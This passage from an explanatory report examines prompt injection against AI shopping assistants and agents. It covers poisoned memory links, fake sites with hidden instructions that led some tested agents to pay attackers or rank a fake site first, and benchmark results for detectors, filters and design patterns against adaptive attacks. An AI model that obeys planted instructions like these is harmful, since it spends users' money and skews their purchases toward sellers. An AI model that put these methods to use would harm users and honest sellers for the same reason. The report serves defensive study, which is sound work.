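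Unlike hidden text on a product page, the prompt in the link reaches the assistant as the user's own message, so training the assistant to distrust web pages doesn't help. The prompt can also affect later answers without the assistant reading the company's page again. But it works only on people who click the link, while hidden text can influence the answer for anyone whose assistant reads the page. Users can also inspect the link before they click, and many assistants let them delete saved memories.

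Microsoft counted attempts and gives no figures for how many people clicked, how often an assistant saved the instruction, or whether anybody bought something different. It reports that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported attacks no longer worked on its own Copilot. But the count also leaves out website buttons whose links didn't appear in the emails. Such buttons are easy to add with free software, which its promoters advertise as a way to grow a website's presence in AI memory.

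Criminals have planted instructions in web pages to manipulate AI agents. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes malicious websites that do this while posing as legitimate services. A news report with the same title (Mascellino, 2026) details two campaigns that the security company found. One site posed as documentation for programmers and told AI agents to buy a $3 license key with cryptocurrency. When Zscaler tested an agent with 26 models, four of them made the payment.

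The other campaign was closer to product promotion. A fake copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, contained hidden instructions for AI agents to rank the site first. Two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the fake site as legitimate when they were given it alone, but no model was fooled when given the real site as well. A shopper's AI may not have this check when a seller praises a new brand of coffee machine, because there is no genuine version to compare it with.

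Researchers at Google and the security company Forcepoint have also found planted instructions on ordinary web pages, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Google's team drew on a collection of 2 to 3 billion pages a month and focused on static websites, including blogs, forums and comment sections.

None of these reports documents an ordinary seller hiding instructions for AI in a product listing. This is only weak evidence that sellers don't do it, because Microsoft examined links in emails, Google focused on static websites, and neither set out to check listings on large marketplaces.

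## Defenses and what they leave open

Dishonest product text can make an AI recommender follow an instruction, such as to recommend only a particular coffee machine, or treat a false claim as true, such as that a cheaper machine has sold out. Most proposed defenses address only the instructions.

### Blocking planted instructions

A simple defense is to filter each page before the LLM reads it, deleting any text that a human visitor can't see. This stops white-on-white text, but a seller can put the same instruction in plain view. The filter may also delete useful information, because honest websites hide text too. Google's spam policies allow text in tabs that open with a click, and a coffee machine's dimensions might appear only in such a tab. Another defense is to look for suspicious phrases, such as a fake heading that announces new instructions. Nestaas and colleagues expect neither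 method to be foolproof, because attacks vary so much.

Developers can also train the model to give the user's instructions priority over retrieved text. In the instruction hierarchy method, the developer's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's and then by anything in a web page or other tool output. Developers fine-tune the model to follow the higher-ranked source, using examples in which the sources conflict. Nestaas and colleagues consider such training only partially effective. The models studied by Ye and colleagues identified the speaker largely by how the text sounded, which may be one reason. Such training may help explain why recent Claude Opus models rarely followed planted instructions in the shopping tests by Louck and colleagues. But those models differ from less resistant ones in many other ways, so the tests can't isolate its effect.

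A separate program, called a detector, can also check retrieved text for injections. Many detectors treat any instruction as an attack, but honest pages contain instructions too, such as advice to choose the 230-volt version of a coffee machine in Europe. In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to distinguish instructions that conflict with the user's request from helpful instructions and from text with no instructions. The detector uses the model's attention scores, which measure how strongly the model links each token of the retrieved text to each token of the request. These links tend to be weaker when an instruction conflicts with the request.

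Jia and colleagues used GPT-4o to write test material for ten shopping agents. They trained the detector AlignSentinel on the material for eight agents and tested it on the other two. Its better version missed 0% of the indirect injections and had a 0% false alarm rate, both rounded to the nearest percentage point. On the same material, two other detectors did worse: Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed every injection, and DataSentinel missed 27%.

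AlignSentinel may do worse in a real store, where the text wasn't all written by one model. Even a very low false alarm rate could be a problem there. A rate of 0.4% would round to zero, but if 100 of a store's 100,000 pages contained an injection, the detector would also flag about 400 clean pages. Jia and colleagues tested injections optimized to evade the detector, but only on general language tasks. The detector missed slightly more of these than of other injections, though they were much less effective at controlling the model.

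### When the attacker adapts

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested defenses against an attacker who keeps rewriting the injection. The attacker gives an LLM the success rate of each earlier version, and the LLM suggests why some failed and writes a new one. After six rounds, the attacker uses the best new version. The shopping test paired each of 20 ordinary tasks with each of nine attack goals, for 180 cases. The table gives results for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks the agent completed without an attack.

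| Defense | What it does | Success of a standard attack | Success of a rewritten attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.9% | 40.6% | 35% |
| Reminder | Tells the agent not to obey retrieved text | 15.0% | 24.4% | 25% |
| PIGuard | Deletes sentences that a classifier flags | 0.0% | 13.3% | 40% |
| ProtectAI | Does the same with another classifier | 0.0% | 1.7% | 0% |
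| DataFilter | Uses an LLM to remove planted instructions | 7.8% | 10.6% | 20% |
| Progent | Allows only actions that fit a policy based on the request | 4.4% | 5.0% | 0% |
| ROPE | Blocks sensitive actions whose details come from untrusted text | 4.4% | 4.4% | 35% |

PIGuard stopped every standard attack, but rewritten attacks still succeeded 13.3% of the time. ProtectAI and Progent stopped nearly all attacks but left the agent unable to complete any ordinary tasks. Small differences in the last column mean little, because each task counts for five percentage points. PIGuard's apparent benefit, for example, is one extra completed task. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, PIGuard reduced the number of completed tasks from three to one.

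ROPE had the best results. It reduced the success rate of rewritten attacks from 40.6% to 4.4% on GPT-4o-mini and from 38.9% to 2.2% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reducing the number of completed tasks on either. However, these attacks were designed to make the agent take an unwanted action, not to change its recommendation. ROPE checks that the details of a sensitive action come from the user. If a user asks for an affordable coffee machine without naming one, the name has to come from the store. ROPE would then presumably have to either block the purchase or accept a choice that a seller's text may have influenced.

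Choosing a model can matter as much as adding a defense. In tests on banking, workplace messaging and travel tasks, rewritten attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, but 1.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Ma and colleagues ran the shopping test only on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and did not test instruction-hierarchy training as a separate defense.

### Reading each review separately

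A developer can also assume that some injections will succeed and limit what they can affect. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea by comparing three designs for a recommender that finds products in a category, such as toasters, and summarizes the pros and cons reviewers mention.

The simplest design gives the LLM the raw reviews all together. A review of one toaster can then tell the LLM to recommend another.

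In a second design, the LLM must quote a review for every pro and con. The user can check the quotes, but may have to count them to learn how many reviewers made a complaint. The quotes also don't show why the LLM didn't recommend another product, so the user may not notice an attack that demotes a competitor.

The design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider more secure uses a separate LLM call for each review. Each call fills in fixed categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use", and a final step combines the results and recommends the products that do best. Suppose a review of coffee machine A contains an instruction to reject machine B. The call that reads this review can return ratings only for machine A, so the instruction never affects machine B. The developer must restrict each call's output, for example to yes or no, because a free-text summary could carry the instruction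 into the final step.

The malicious review can still distort the summary of machine A. It might tell the LLM to answer yes in every category, although a glowing fake review would have the same effect. Suppose 12 of 20 honest reviews call the machine easy to use, a share of 60%. One malicious review can raise this to 13 of 21 (62%) or lower it to 12 of 21 (57%). In general, one review added to n others can change the share by at most

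1 / (n + 1).

This is less than 5 percentage points for a product with 20 other reviews, but 33 points for a product with two. The design also doesn't stop a seller from posting dozens of fake reviews.

Fixed categories make the recommender less flexible. If leaks are not a category, the final recommendation will ignore complaints about a leaking tank. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having an LLM propose categories first. They argue for the design based on how it works and report no attack success rates for it.

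### Checking false claims

Attackers can rewrite an injected instruction as a false claim to avoid detection. In a banking test by Ma and colleagues, PIGuard removed most of an instruction planted in a bill, but it let through a version written as ordinary billing details with the attacker's account number, and the agent paid the attacker. A detector would have to know the correct account number to catch such text.

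A system can look for false claims by comparing sources. Nestaas and colleagues discuss a method in which separate LLM calls read different parts of the search results, and the system combines their answers. This works well for a question such as who the president of the United States is, because if nine pages give the right name and one gives another, a majority vote produces the right answer.

But if ten manufacturers' pages each praise their own coffee machine, ten calls may recommend ten different machines. Even a clear winner might not be the best machine, because a seller with several websites would get several votes. Checking sources can't settle whether a machine makes the best coffee at any price, but it is more useful for specific facts, such as whether a cheaper machine has really sold out. In tests by Louck and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 sometimes checked this with the merchant.

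The system can also show which text led to a recommendation. In an example from Nestaas and colleagues, an LLM recommends a product because of a dubious claim that the product funds world peace. A shopper who saw this reason would probably ignore the recommendation. But reliable attribution is still an unsolved problem, and an LLM may give a plausible reason that didn't drive its choice. An injection can also instruct the LLM not to mention the injected text.

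Even accurate attribution helps only if the user reads it, and many people use an AI recommender to avoid reading product pages. Sellers can also read the attribution, and if it shows that a certain claim influenced a recommendation, other sellers can copy the claim.

Another possible defense is to check whether a review's text matches its rating. Wang and colleagues tested whether agents already notice a mismatch. They paired a negative review designed to make an agent cancel an order with either a matching rating or an opposite one. On GPT-5, the mismatch reduced the attack's success rate from 55.56% to 19.44%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was 86.11% in both cases. A store could check for mismatches without changing the agent, but attackers set the rating themselves and can choose one that matches. The test measured canceled orders, so the effect on product recommendations may differ.

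### Approving a purchase

A shopping agent can ask for approval before it pays, and the user can set a spending limit. Both can prevent an unwanted purchase, whether an injected instruction or a false claim led the agent to it. A $100 limit would stop the agent from buying a $400 coffee machine, but not from choosing a poor machine for $95 over a better one for $80.

User approval has the same weakness. In StakeBench's same-category attacks, a user who asked for an affordable coffee machine sees one in the cart and has no obvious reason to object. To spot the problem, the user would also need to see the machines the agent rejected and compare the options without relying on the agent's description of them.

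Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that tired or overloaded users may approve unsafe actions. In their discussion of email assistants, they add that checking an action is harder by voice than on a computer screen. The same probably applies to shopping through a smart speaker.

A developer can also make the agent commit to a list of actions before it reads any product text. The list might be to search for coffee machines, compare them and put one in the cart. A malicious review then can't make the agent cancel an earlier order, because canceling isn't on the list. It can still influence which machine the agent puts in the cart.

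### Company safeguards and rules for sellers

Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) lists safeguards in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Azure AI services, including filters for known injection patterns, methods for separating the user's instructions from outside content, controls over saved memories, and monitoring for new attacks. Microsoft gives no success rates for them. It also advises users to ask the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and provide references, but the explanation comes from the same assistant that the attacker may have manipulated.

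Search engines try to deter attacks by punishing websites. Sites that break Google's spam policies, including the ban on manipulating AI responses, may rank lower or disappear from the results. The policies also forbid cloaking, which means showing search engines different content from what visitors see. Without that rule, a seller could show an instruction to Google's software and a clean page to everyone else.

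Since 2024, Microsoft's Bing Webmaster Guidelines have forbidden content that "attempts to perform prompt injection attacks on language models used by Bing", as Search Engine Roundtable reported that July. An update reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)* in February 2026 extended the guidelines to Copilot. According to Search Engine Journal, the rewritten rule on keyword stuffing also covers content designed to trigger citations or AI responses. It could therefore apply to some persuasive copy that contains no instructions.

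The threat of removal matters most to sellers that depend on search traffic, and less to a seller that can open a new website or a reviewer who plants text on somebody else's page. These rules govern search results, so a marketplace has to police the reviews that its shopping assistant reads itself.

Consumer law may cover some of these cases. In the United States, for example, a Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 bans fake reviews, such as an invented story about a broken coffee machine. It is less clear how such a rule would apply to a sentence that is only an instruction to an AI to choose a particular machine, because the instruction makes no claim about the product.
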